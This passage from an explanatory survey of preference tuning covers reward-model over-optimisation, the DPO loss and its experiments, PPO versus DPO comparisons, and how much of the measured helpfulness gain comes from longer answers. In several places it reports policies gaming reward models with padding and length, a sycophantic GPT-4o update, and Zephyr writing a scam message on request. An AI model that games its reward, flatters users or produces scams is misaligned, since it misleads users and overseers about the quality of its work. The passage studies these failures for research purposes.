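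A policy can exploit systematic errors in the reward model. Suppose longer answers were nearly always better in the comparisons, because the short ones left things out. A reward model could learn to reward length itself. The policy then writes increasingly long answers, and beyond the lengths that labellers saw, the score keeps rising even though the extra text is padding. Gao and colleagues had seen policies in InstructGPT's setting write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. Developers' checks can also miss over-optimisation. Lambert, in *Lecture 9*, notes that the training run behind a sycophantic GPT-4o update, which OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, had looked healthy on its metrics.

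Anthropic's team used a simple test for the problem. They split their comparisons in half, trained one reward model on each half, and trained policies against only one of the two. Both reward models then scored the policies' answers. The scores were similar at first, but after about 150,000 training samples (answers written by the policy during reinforcement learning), the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other, because the policy was exploiting its quirks. The test probably understates the problem, since both reward models were trained on comparisons from the same pool of labellers and would share any mistake those labellers made consistently. In a more direct check, crowdworkers compared snapshots of the policy taken during training, and its improvement did not match what the scores predicted.

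Gao and colleagues wanted to measure the whole curve, but that would have taken more human labels than they could afford. They replaced the human labellers with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT, and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

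The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose, peaked and fell. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fit the gold score *R* well:

- Best-of-*n*: R = d(α − β*d*)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log *d*)

Here α is roughly how fast true quality improves at first, and β is how strongly over-optimisation reduces it (a different β from the KL coefficient). For best-of-*n*, with invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the gold score peaks at 1 when *d* is 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. By the time *d* reaches 4, the whole gain is gone. The team chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, then tested it successfully on new data up to *n* = 60,000.

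A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The amount of comparison data, however, mattered a lot. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as much data helped, but training on the same data four times did not.

The study's main weakness is that it measures quality with a gold model similar to the proxies, rather than with human judgments, so the gold model's errors count as the truth. The experiment also leaves out the gap between what labellers choose and what they want. Its policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may not hold for systems that can. However, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms (2024)*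 found that the formula for the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods such as DPO, which train no separate reward model, when GPT-4's judgments are the measure of quality.

### Stopping early, and how early

The KL penalty is the standard defence, but there is little evidence that it does more than stopping training early would. When Gao and colleagues varied its strength, the gold score at a given KL divergence stayed the same. The penalty only made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping sooner would have, and it widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings, and they tested only one set-up. Meta's team reports that the penalty made training more stable and reduced cases where high scores went with poor human ratings, but gives no figures.

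If the penalty is mainly a way to stop in time, developers need to know how far they can safely go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an answer for an idealised case in which the quality of answers follows a bell curve. With *M* comparisons and a KL divergence of at most *K*, the largest possible gain grows roughly in proportion to:

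√min(log M, K)

The smaller of the KL allowance and log *M* sets the limit. An allowance far below log *M* leaves information in the comparisons unused, and one far above it lets the policy exploit the reward model's errors. The allowance should therefore grow slowly, with the logarithm of the dataset's size. Under this formula, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only about 11%.

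Aouad and colleagues tested the part of the formula about data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest reward model, the square root of log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable gain, compared with 99.0% for plain log *M* and 57% for a straight line in *M*. The experiment is therefore much better evidence for steeply diminishing returns than for the exact formula. Unlike a normal preference dataset, theirs had 300 pairs for every prompt, so the smallest version covered just two prompts and the largest 1,000. Nobody has yet run the test with human labels or with a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

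### Better reward models and fresher comparisons

Larger reward models are harder to exploit. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the drag term β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, so the gold score peaked later and higher. In Anthropic's split-data test, the reward models trained on the two halves also agreed for longer when they were larger. Policies trained against small reward models eventually did badly when a 52-billion-parameter one scored them. This is among the better-supported findings about over-optimisation because it held with both synthetic and human labels.

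A larger reward model still needs comparisons of answers like the ones the policy currently gives. Anthropic collected its "online" data through iterated online RLHF. Roughly every week, the team added comparisons of answers from its latest policies to the existing data, then trained a new reward model and a new policy on the combined data. RLHF tends to make a policy's answers more alike, which would have made the new comparisons less informative, so the team deployed several versions of the policy to crowdworkers at once.

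The new comparisons were harder to predict. Anthropic's final reward model predicted the crowdworkers' choice 74% of the time on the original data, 70% on answers from rejection sampling, and 67% on answers from the online policies. Good answers are harder to tell apart, and the reward model most needed to learn these distinctions.

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the online models, but those models also had about 20% more data and better training settings. Anthropic therefore ran a controlled test with two 52-billion-parameter policies. One used a reward model trained on about 44,000 comparisons from the original data. The other used a reward model trained on the same number, with about 15,000 each from the original, rejection-sampled and online data. All other settings were identical, and both runs trained only for helpfulness. Crowdworkers preferred the policy trained with the mixed data,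 so the improvement did not come from having more comparisons. The test can't separate the effect of online data from that of rejection sampling, and it included only one pair of runs.

Gao and colleagues' formula suggests why repeated rounds help. If a policy covers the same total distance *d* in *k* rounds, with a new reward model each time, the final gold score is β*d* log *k* higher than with a single round. This gain offsets the loss from systematic errors, but random noise in the scores does as much harm as before. The calculation assumes that each new reward model is as good as the last and that distances add up, but they tested neither assumption.

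### How accurate are reward models now?

A reward model's accuracy is much easier to measure than its resistance to exploitation. *RewardBench* (2024) gave researchers a common test of whether a reward model scores a good answer to a prompt higher than a bad one. Scores improved quickly but became less informative. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF.

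*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test than the original RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts. The reward model has to pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. Most of the prompts came from real users and had never been published, which makes it less likely that developers had trained on them. Models scored about 20 points lower than on the original. The best model, with only 8 billion parameters, averaged 84.1%. It scored above 96% on safety and on spotting off-topic answers but just 66.3% on following precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u". Large general-purpose models acting as judges also had trouble with precise instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 61.9% and Claude Opus 4 scored 41.9%. A policy trained against such a reward model would often get a higher reward for breaking this kind of instruction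 than for following it.

A reward model's benchmark accuracy is a good predictor of how well it performs in rejection sampling. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers on maths, coding, factual and other tasks. They found a correlation of 0.87 between a model's benchmark score and the quality of the answers it chose.

Benchmark accuracy was a poor guide to how well a reward model would work in PPO. The team trained one policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT from the Allen Institute for AI, against 17 different reward models. The policy's average score across nine tests started at 54.1. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 raised it to about 60, so accuracy beyond a modest level added almost nothing. Some of the most accurate reward models barely helped. They had started from Llama 3.1 Instruct, a different model from the policy, though both descend from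 the same base model. Reward models trained on different prompts from those used in PPO also did noticeably worse.

The gap makes sense if PPO changes the policy's answers so much that a reward model's accuracy on other models' answers is a poor guide to its accuracy on the policy's, though the experiment doesn't establish the cause. Malik and colleagues advise developers using PPO to train their own reward model from the model they are trying to improve, copying the top-scoring reward model's recipe rather than downloading it.

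## Can a model learn from comparisons without a reward model?

PPO runs four networks, including a reward model that has to suit the policy. Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from the same preference pairs with two networks, the policy and a frozen copy of its starting point. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives the method from the RLHF objective and shows that the policy's own probabilities can replace the reward model's scores.

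### Deriving the loss

RLHF looks for the policy with the highest average score after subtracting the KL penalty. This problem has an exact solution, which researchers knew before DPO:

π\*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The best policy, π\*, multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β), so answers with higher scores become more likely. Dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the candle wax example, the short answer scored 1 point more than the long one, so the formula multiplies the odds of the short answer against the long one by about 7.4 when β is 0.5 and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

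The formula is no use for training as it stands, because Z(x) is a sum over every answer the model could possibly write. But it can be rearranged to give the score in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log( π\*(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the gap between two answers' scores, and Z(x) cancels out of that gap because it depends on the prompt alone. What remains is a prediction of the labeller's choice that contains nothing except probabilities from the two models. Rafailov and colleagues put the policy in training, π, in place of π\* and used the same loss as for a reward model:

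loss = −log σ( β log( π(chosen) / π₀(chosen) ) − β log( π(rejected) / π₀(rejected) ) )

Suppose β is 0.1, and training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer by 2 and lowered that of the rejected answer by 3. The margin is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, so the model predicts a 62% chance that a labeller prefers the chosen answer, and the loss is 0.47. Before training, both changes were zero, so the prediction was 50% and the loss was 0.69.

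Each training step raises the chosen answer's log-probability and lowers the rejected answer's. The size of the push is proportional to the probability that the model gives to the wrong choice, which is 38% here. If the margin were −0.5, that probability would be 62%, so pairs that the model ranks wrongly have more influence. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a simpler version without this weighting, the language model could degenerate.

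### The first experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. In the most controlled task, a model had to write positive continuations of film reviews. A sentiment classifier supplied the preferences, so the researchers knew the true reward. DPO achieved the highest reward at every KL divergence, even compared with PPO trained directly on the classifier's scores. Both methods have the same objective, so PPO must have been optimising it less well.

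The second task was summarising Reddit posts, using human comparisons that OpenAI had released. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's beat them 57% of the time. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. When the same two models summarised news articles, which they had not trained on, their win rates fell to 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO.

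The third task used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. DPO did about as well as using a reward model to pick the best of 128 answers, but it needed only one answer per question. The comparison with PPO is weak on this task because the team relied on a public PPO model that they could not get to beat a base model with 2.8 billion parameters. The experiments therefore show that DPO works and is easy to set up, but they provide less evidence about how it compares with PPO when experts run it.

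### Zephyr and Tülu 3

*Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) applied DPO to Mistral 7B, an open base model with 7 billion parameters, without using any hand-labelled data. The team at the AI company Hugging Face first fine-tuned the model on about 200,000 conversations generated by GPT-3.5. They then ran DPO on a public dataset of 64,000 prompts, for which GPT-4 had scored answers from four models. They used the highest-scoring answer to each prompt as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three.

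The team measured what DPO added to SFT on two tests judged by GPT-4. On MT-Bench, which is scored out of 10, one pass through the preference data raised the score from 6.64 to 7.00. On AlpacaEval, which measures the win rate against an older OpenAI model, the change from 85.7% to 86.1% was well within the margin of error. The final version of Zephyr, after three passes, reached 7.34 and 90.6%. Meta's Llama 2 chat model, which is ten times as large and was tuned using over a million human comparisons, scored 6.86 and 92.7%.

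Tunstall and colleagues also tested whether the model improved only because it saw better answers. They fine-tuned it to imitate the chosen answers and ignore the rejected ones, and its scores dropped to 6.19 and 78.5%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the contrast between the two answers. DPO could not replace SFT. The base model scored 4.76 when trained directly with DPO, partly because it had never learned the chat format.

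These results probably overstate Zephyr's quality, because GPT-4 both supplied the preferences and judged the outcome. Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 tends to favour models trained on its own output. They also did not address safety. When they asked Zephyr for a scam text message, it wrote one and added a disclaimer that the message was for educational purposes.

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, used DPO on a larger scale, as the middle stage between SFT and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on 271,409 pairs and the 70-billion-parameter one on 334,302, with GPT-4o rating the answers. The team at the Allen Institute for AI published the data and tested many of their choices:

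- More prompts helped, but more pairs from the same prompts did not. Recombining the answers in one dataset to get 383,000 pairs instead of 64,000 left the average score about the same.
- Including answers from Tülu's own SFT model gave better results than using only other models' answers, which supports the case for on-policy data.
- On an early version of the model, which averaged 55.7 after SFT, ordinary DPO lowered the average to 55.2. A variant that divides each answer's log-probabilities by its length, to counter the bias towards long answers, raised it to 57.3. With other settings, the same variant scored as low as 46.8.

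The largest Tülu 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, averaged 77.5 across ten tests after SFT, 79.6 after DPO and 80.7 after the final stage. DPO mostly improved the quality of conversation, as judged by another model. Nearly all of its gain came from one test, a version of AlpacaEval that corrects for length, where the win rate rose from 30.4% to 49.8%. Scores fell from 63.4 to 59.9 on competition mathematics and from 87.7 to 85.5 on safety.

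### Why small teams took it up

DPO appeals to developers largely because it needs less computation than PPO. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that generating answers took up more than 95% of PPO's training time, and DPO doesn't generate answers during training. Developers can also save memory by calculating the frozen copy's probabilities for the whole dataset in advance, as Lambert and colleagues did, so that the copy isn't needed during training.

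In one of the Tülu 3 experiments, PPO took about 28 hours on two machines and DPO took about four hours on one, a 14-fold difference in machine time. PPO's average score was similar but slightly lower, though the team had not tuned the reward model. The team chose DPO for preference tuning because it let them try more ideas. Training Zephyr took two to four hours on 16 of Nvidia's A100 chips. With public preference data, a small group could now do preference tuning without labellers, a reward model or expertise in reinforcement learning.

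DPO is still in use. *Jais 2* (2026), which describes a family of open models designed mainly for Arabic, reports using it to train on more than 200,000 preference pairs.

### Is it equivalent to RLHF?

DPO and RLHF have the same best policy in theory, but they can give different results in practice. The proof assumes that an idealised problem is solved perfectly, whereas a real dataset covers only a few of the answers a model could write.

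DPO's loss depends only on the gap between two changes in log-probability. In the worked example, the chosen answer rose by 2 and the rejected answer fell by 3. If the chosen answer had fallen by 1 and the rejected answer by 6, the margin would still be 0.5 and the loss still 0.47. The model would be less likely to write either answer, and the lost probability would have to go to other answers, possibly ones no labeller has compared.

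Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, construct an extreme case with three possible answers. The starting model writes each of the first two half the time and never writes the third. The only comparison in the dataset prefers the first to the second. DPO's loss doesn't directly penalize answers outside the dataset, so it is as low as possible once the second answer's probability reaches zero, however the remaining probability is split between the other two. One such solution reduces the preferred answer from 50% to 10% and writes the third 90% of the time. RLHF can't reach this solution, because its KL penalty applies to everything the policy writes and would be infinite for an answer that the starting model never gives.

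A second problem arises when the starting model is much more likely to write the rejected answer than the chosen one. Suppose it was 1,100 times as likely. After the changes in the worked example, the policy would still be about seven times as likely to write the rejected answer, even though the loss had fallen. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only under an assumption that is usually left unstated. When that assumption fails, DPO optimises improvement over the starting model rather than agreement with human preferences, and training can converge on a policy that is more likely to write the rejected answers than the chosen ones.

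Researchers have proposed many variants of DPO. If labellers always prefer one answer in a pair, DPO's loss keeps falling as the model favours that answer more strongly, so the model can overfit. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) explains that identity preference optimization (IPO) adds regularisation to prevent this. IPO also does not rely on the Bradley-Terry model, according to *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026). Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) learns from single answers marked as desirable or undesirable, so it doesn't need pairs.

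### PPO against DPO

Xu and colleagues compared PPO and DPO on a safety dataset, starting from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that gave safe answers 41.6% of the time. PPO raised this to 99.5% and DPO to 55.4%. The starting model had learned from a different dataset, so its answers differed from those in the comparisons. After the researchers fine-tuned it on safe answers from the safety dataset, DPO reached 71.8%.

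Training on fresh data closed the rest of the gap in safety. In iterative DPO, the current model writes new answers, a reward model labels them, DPO trains on the new pairs, and the cycle repeats. After two rounds, 99.7% of answers were safe. But the evaluation model rated the answers much less helpful than PPO's, and iterative DPO needs a reward model, which DPO was designed to avoid.

The largest difference was in competitive programming. On one set of problems, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 15.2% after SFT, 22.4% after PPO, 3.2% after iterative DPO and none after ordinary DPO, which had begun to produce meaningless code. These results are poor evidence about learning from human preferences, because PPO's reward came from running the programs against tests. PPO's results also depended heavily on the training setup. With small batches, PPO cut the model's success rate on introductory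 problems in another set from 38.6% to 18.0%. The rate reached 44.4% only after three changes to the training method. Comparisons that use a badly tuned PPO will therefore make DPO look better than it is.

Ivison and colleagues compared the two methods more evenly. They used DPO and PPO to train a 13-billion-parameter model on each of the same five preference datasets, then scored the results on 11 benchmarks. PPO had the higher average on every dataset, but by a mean of only 0.7 points. It led by 2.9 points on coding and 1.3 on reasoning, but trailed by 2.5 on truthfulness. Its 2.3-point lead on safety came almost entirely from one dataset of votes by visitors to a public chatbot site. Training on that data with DPO made the model much less safe, while PPO reduced safety less.

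The choice of data made a far bigger difference than the choice between DPO and PPO. The model averaged 56.8 before preference tuning and between 51.5 and 61.0 after DPO, depending on which of 14 datasets Ivison and colleagues used. A team with a limited budget would gain more from finding better comparisons than from switching to PPO.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reconciles the two studies by arguing that DPO does well when the comparisons are diverse, and PPO does better when the model needs to explore answers that the comparisons don't cover. Most of the evidence fits this explanation. DPO is a good approximation to RLHF for conversation, which public datasets cover well, but a worse one when the starting model's answers differ greatly from those in the data.

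### When the task changes

Whether a model trains on fixed or fresh answers also affects how well its training carries over to new material. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained two base models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, on preferences from one domain and tested them on another. The three domain pairs were summarizing Reddit posts and news articles, answering engineering and cooking questions, and responding safely to prompts about cybercrime and violence.

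They compared five methods. Besides DPO, KTO and PPO, they tested ORPO, which combines imitation of the chosen answer with a preference term and needs no frozen model, and GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares each answer with others to the same prompt instead of using a value function. GPT-5 nano judged the summaries against human-written ones. These are the win rates for Llama when both SFT and preference tuning used only Reddit data:

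| Method | Reddit posts | News articles | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | 59.6% | 36.1% | 23.5 |
| DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% | 31.8 |
| KTO | 81.1% | 51.1% | 30.0 |
| ORPO | 61.0% | 35.3% | 25.7 |
| PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% | −15.4 |
| GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that methods trained on fixed pairs specialise too much in the original domain and that GRPO does not. The gaps support this conclusion, but DPO, PPO and GRPO have almost the same win rates on news. DPO's gap is large because it did so well on Reddit, so on these numbers a developer who cared about both kinds of text would choose it over GRPO. PPO's negative gap doesn't show an advantage either, since PPO training made the model worse at summarising Reddit posts than SFT alone.

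In the other two tests, the pattern was less clear. Moving from engineering to cooking changed win rates by about 8 points at most, partly because the judge did not penalise cooking advice in an engineer's style. When the researchers told it to penalise the wrong style, models trained only on engineering data mostly lost 3 to 4 points. On safety, KTO did best among methods that used no data from the new domain. Without an SFT stage, 76.5% of the KTO-trained OLMo model's answers to prompts about violence passed a moderation tool, compared with 58.1% for DPO.

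The source of the data again mattered more than the method. Karouzos and colleagues had a larger model write answers to prompts from the new domain and treated each as better than the dataset's original answer. Training on these pairs raised DPO's win rate on news from 58.1% to 78.5%. Simply imitating the larger model's answers worked better, reaching 83.4%. A tenth of the data was nearly always enough to get almost the same result.

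The improvement came with a loss of variety. The researchers generated 16 summaries of each article and measured how much they differed in meaning. The score was 0.46 for SFT on Reddit data and 0.24 for DPO. When the larger model's answers were used as training data, the methods that use fixed pairs scored between 0.07 and 0.08, while PPO scored 0.22 and GRPO 0.25. Summaries of articles about food trends, a Greek island and football all began "The article discusses" and followed the same template. About 10% of the summaries matched the template closely, as did a similar share of the larger model's own, compared with 0.2% of those written by people. The judge did not penalise the repetition because it was given only one summary at a time and each was fluent on its own.

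## How much more helpful did models become?

Win rates, usually judged by people, are the main evidence that preference tuning makes models more helpful. They are a sensible measure because people generally prefer answers that serve them better. But preference tuning trains models to win this kind of comparison, so a high win rate mainly confirms that the training worked. It is weaker evidence that models improved in ways the judges didn't check, such as accuracy.

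### Summaries of Reddit posts

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) returned to summarization, where OpenAI's earlier model had learned to copy whole sentences. This time the team trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept checking their judgments. The labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%).

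The team collected about 65,000 comparisons and used them to train models with a reward model and PPO. Labellers then compared the models' summaries with those the Reddit users had written for their own posts. They preferred the summaries from the preference-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters 61% of the time, and those from the 6.7-billion-parameter version about 70% of the time. They preferred the summaries from a model ten times as large as the smaller one, but trained only to imitate the users' summaries, 43% of the time.

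Labellers also rated the summaries out of seven. The 6.7-billion-parameter model got full marks 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the Reddit users. The biggest improvement was in coverage, or how much of the important information a summary included. A longer summary can cover more, and the preference-tuned models had learned to write longer ones. After an adjustment for length, the 6.7-billion-parameter model still beat the users' summaries about 65% of the time. Length accounted for about a third of its lead over the supervised model.

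The improvement carried over to news articles, which the models had not trained on. The preference-tuned model summarised them almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries, and its summaries were about half as long. The news model was not a strong baseline, since labellers preferred the first three sentences of an article to the summaries it had learned from.

The supervised models imitated whatever Reddit users had written, whereas the comparisons took thousands of hours of trained labellers' time. Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to have labellers put similar effort into writing good summaries for a model to imitate, so the experiment lacks that important baseline. Some of the gain may therefore come from careful human work in general rather than from comparisons.

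### What each step added to InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues did have labellers write demonstrations, so their results are better evidence of what comparisons add. They tested the models on prompts from customers whose data they had not used in training. Labellers preferred answers from the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to answers from GPT-3, which is more than 100 times as large. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time.

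A better prompt closes part of that gap. Two researchers each spent an hour looking for examples to put before a request so that GPT-3 would follow instructions, and the team used the text the reward model scored highest. InstructGPT still beat the prompted GPT-3 71% of the time. SFT on the labellers' demonstrations worked better than prompting, and reinforcement learning on their rankings worked better still. InstructGPT beat the 175-billion-parameter SFT model 73.4% of the time.

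These figures support the order of the methods, but they don't show how much each step contributed to the gain. InstructGPT beat the SFT model about as often as it beat prompted GPT-3, even though the SFT model was better than prompted GPT-3. The last step also added human rankings on 33,000 prompts to the 13,000 demonstrations. Nobody tested how much the SFT model would have improved if the same extra labour had gone into more demonstrations.

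Labellers also answered narrower questions about each output. InstructGPT attempted the right task more often than GPT-3 and more often kept to explicit limits, such as a maximum of two paragraphs. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, such as summarising a document, it made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. This result is more informative than a general preference because labellers could check the answer against the prompt. But a comparison with GPT-3 cannot separate the effect of the rankings from that of the demonstrations.

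The evidence on truthfulness is less clear. Ouyang and colleagues write in their introduction that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In their results, however, they call the improvements "small but significant". The smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. InstructGPT still made simple mistakes, such as accepting a false premise in a question or hedging at length when the answer was easy.

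### Assistants in conversation

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, crowdworkers chatted with two models at once and chose the better reply at each turn. Anthropic's team converted the win rates into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. A gap of 100 Elo points means the stronger model is preferred 64% of the time.

RLHF started from a model with Anthropic's assistant prompt built in, with no training on demonstrations in between, so the comparison measures what RLHF adds to prompting. Crowdworkers found the models more helpful after RLHF, and collecting new comparisons each week raised the scores further. On TruthfulQA, only the larger models improved, and the gain grew with size.

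The team also hired professional writers to compose conversations in which an assistant gave helpful, honest and high-quality answers. Crowdworkers preferred the model's answers to the writers' about 57% of the time, a lead of about 50 Elo points. The researchers warn that the result may not hold for real tasks and that nobody was trying to trick the model into making mistakes. The model had also trained on thousands of choices by crowdworkers like those judging it, an advantage the writers lacked. The crowdworkers often overlooked dead links, so they may also have missed errors that a professional writer would have avoided.

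Meta's evaluation of Llama 2 was larger, with about 4,000 prompts and three people judging each comparison. Touvron and colleagues report that the 70-billion-parameter chat model won 36% of its comparisons with ChatGPT, tied 31.5% and lost the remaining 32.5%, so the two were about equal. The 34-billion-parameter version won more than 75% of its comparisons with open models of similar size. These results show that Llama 2 was a good assistant for 2023, but they don't isolate the effect of preference tuning, because the competing models also had different base models.

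Meta's comparison of successive Llama 2 versions comes closer to isolating the effect of preference tuning. The team compared the SFT versions and five RLHF versions with ChatGPT, using its own reward models as judges. By this measure, Llama 2 passed ChatGPT after the third RLHF version. Because the reward models might favour a model trained to score well on them, the team also used GPT-4 as a judge. The lead shrank, but the final version still won more than 60% of the time. In the human evaluation, it won about 53% of the comparisons that were not ties. The lead was largest with the reward models and smallest with human judges, though the prompts differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

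The human evaluation was limited too. It included no coding or reasoning prompts, and people judged only the last answer in a conversation. They agreed with one another least when the two models performed similarly, as Llama 2 and ChatGPT did.

### Do other judges agree?

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether InstructGPT had merely learned the tastes of the roughly 40 contractors who produced its training data. They recruited a second group of labellers who had produced none of that data, and this group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the contractors did.

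In a similar test of its reward models, the team divided the original labellers into five groups, trained a reward model on the choices of four and tested it on the fifth, rotating through all the groups. Accuracy was 69.6% for the group left out, only slightly below the 72.4% for the groups used in training, so most of what a reward model learned from one set of labellers also applied to another.

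These tests rule out overfitting to a few individuals, but not mistakes that labellers share. In OpenAI's earlier work on summaries, a second group of hurried labellers could easily have preferred copied sentences too. Ouyang and colleagues say more work is needed to find out how the models perform with broader groups of users.

Stiennon and colleagues tested their reward models in a way that depends less on taste. They asked labellers to improve summaries with the smallest possible edits, then checked whether the reward model scored the edited version higher. The larger reward model did so 82.8% of the time, almost as often as a separate group of people preferred the edited version (84.1%). It also nearly always gave a lower score to a summary in which the researchers had swapped people's roles. But it favoured length more than people did: when an edit improved a summary by shortening it,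 the model scored the better version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time.

### How much of the gain is length?

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, investigated how much of RLHF's apparent success comes from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three public datasets, starting from SFT models. WebGPT contains long answers to general questions, with human preferences. The Stack Exchange data contains technical answers, with preferences taken from users' upvotes. In RLCD, a model generated both the good and the bad replies in a conversation from different prompts.

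| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer before PPO | 100 tokens | 203 tokens | 59 tokens |
| Average answer after PPO | 230 tokens | 257 tokens | 94 tokens |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate of PPO against SFT | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate against SFT when the reward is length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The researchers calculated the shares in the third row by grouping answers of similar length and measuring how much the reward rose within each group. On WebGPT, almost all of the gain came from longer answers. That estimate is uncertain because few answers from the two models were of similar length. When the researchers used a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share not due to length rose to 15%.

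For the test in the last row, Singhal and colleagues discarded the reward model and rewarded the policy only for approaching a target length, such as 156 tokens on WebGPT. These models beat the SFT models about as often as models trained on preferences did.

Two other results suggest that preference tuning does more than teach models to pad their answers. Singhal and colleagues generated eight answers with the SFT model and chose the longest. On WebGPT, these averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time, while the model trained on length alone won 56% with answers of 118 tokens, so training for length must have changed more than the length of the answers. They suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the model had to become more descriptive to make its answers longer. Without the penalty, its win rate on WebGPT fell to 53%.

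On WebGPT, most of the extra length was unnecessary. When the team rescaled the rewards during training, PPO's answers shrank from 230 tokens to 128, but the shorter answers still won 49% of comparisons with the longer ones. On the other two datasets, rescaling lowered the win rate to 46% and 41%.

All these win rates come from AI models imitating human judges, and these models may favour long answers. The study therefore shows that length can badly confound reward models and win rates, but not how much people gained from the extra text. Stiennon and colleagues used human judgments to estimate that length explained a third of the gap, but even the longest summaries in their task were only a few dozen words.

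Benchmark developers have since tried to remove the effect of answer length. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) uses a statistical model of the judge's choices to estimate what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. The corrected scores matched rankings by human voters on a public chatbot site more closely than the original scores did. DPO raised Tülu 3's score on a version of this test by about 19 points, so longer answers can't account for all of the improvement, at least as measured by an AI judge.

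### Could a few good examples do as much?

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) questioned whether a good assistant needs preference data at all. It fine-tuned a Llama model with 65 billion parameters on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without any comparisons. In 65% of cases, people judged its answers at least as good as those of an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. They judged its answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases and preferred GPT-4's in the other 57%.

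*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) introduced URIAL, a method that requires no training and instead puts three example answers and some general instructions in front of each request to a base model. On the researchers' own test, the largest Llama 2 base model with URIAL matched its chat version, which had been trained with SFT and RLHF. But *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) later found that URIAL did worse than fine-tuning on MT-Bench and the length-controlled AlpacaEval, especially with stronger base models.

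InstructGPT's results had already suggested that prompting and demonstrations account for much of the improvement over a base model. LIMA and URIAL make a stronger case for this, and show that relatively few examples can be enough to produce a pleasant and reasonably competent assistant. They leave open whether human comparisons still help after a model has learned all it can from good examples.

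### What preference data adds to recent models

In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) compared imitation with preference tuning. The team, led by the Allen Institute for AI, started with a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model that averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks after SFT on more than two million examples. When they trained it to imitate answers from Qwen3 32B, a stronger model that averaged 83.2, its average fell to 64.5. When they instead paired the same answers with much worse ones from Qwen3 0.6B, which averaged 35.1, and used DPO to teach their model to prefer the better answer in each pair, its average rose to 72.9.

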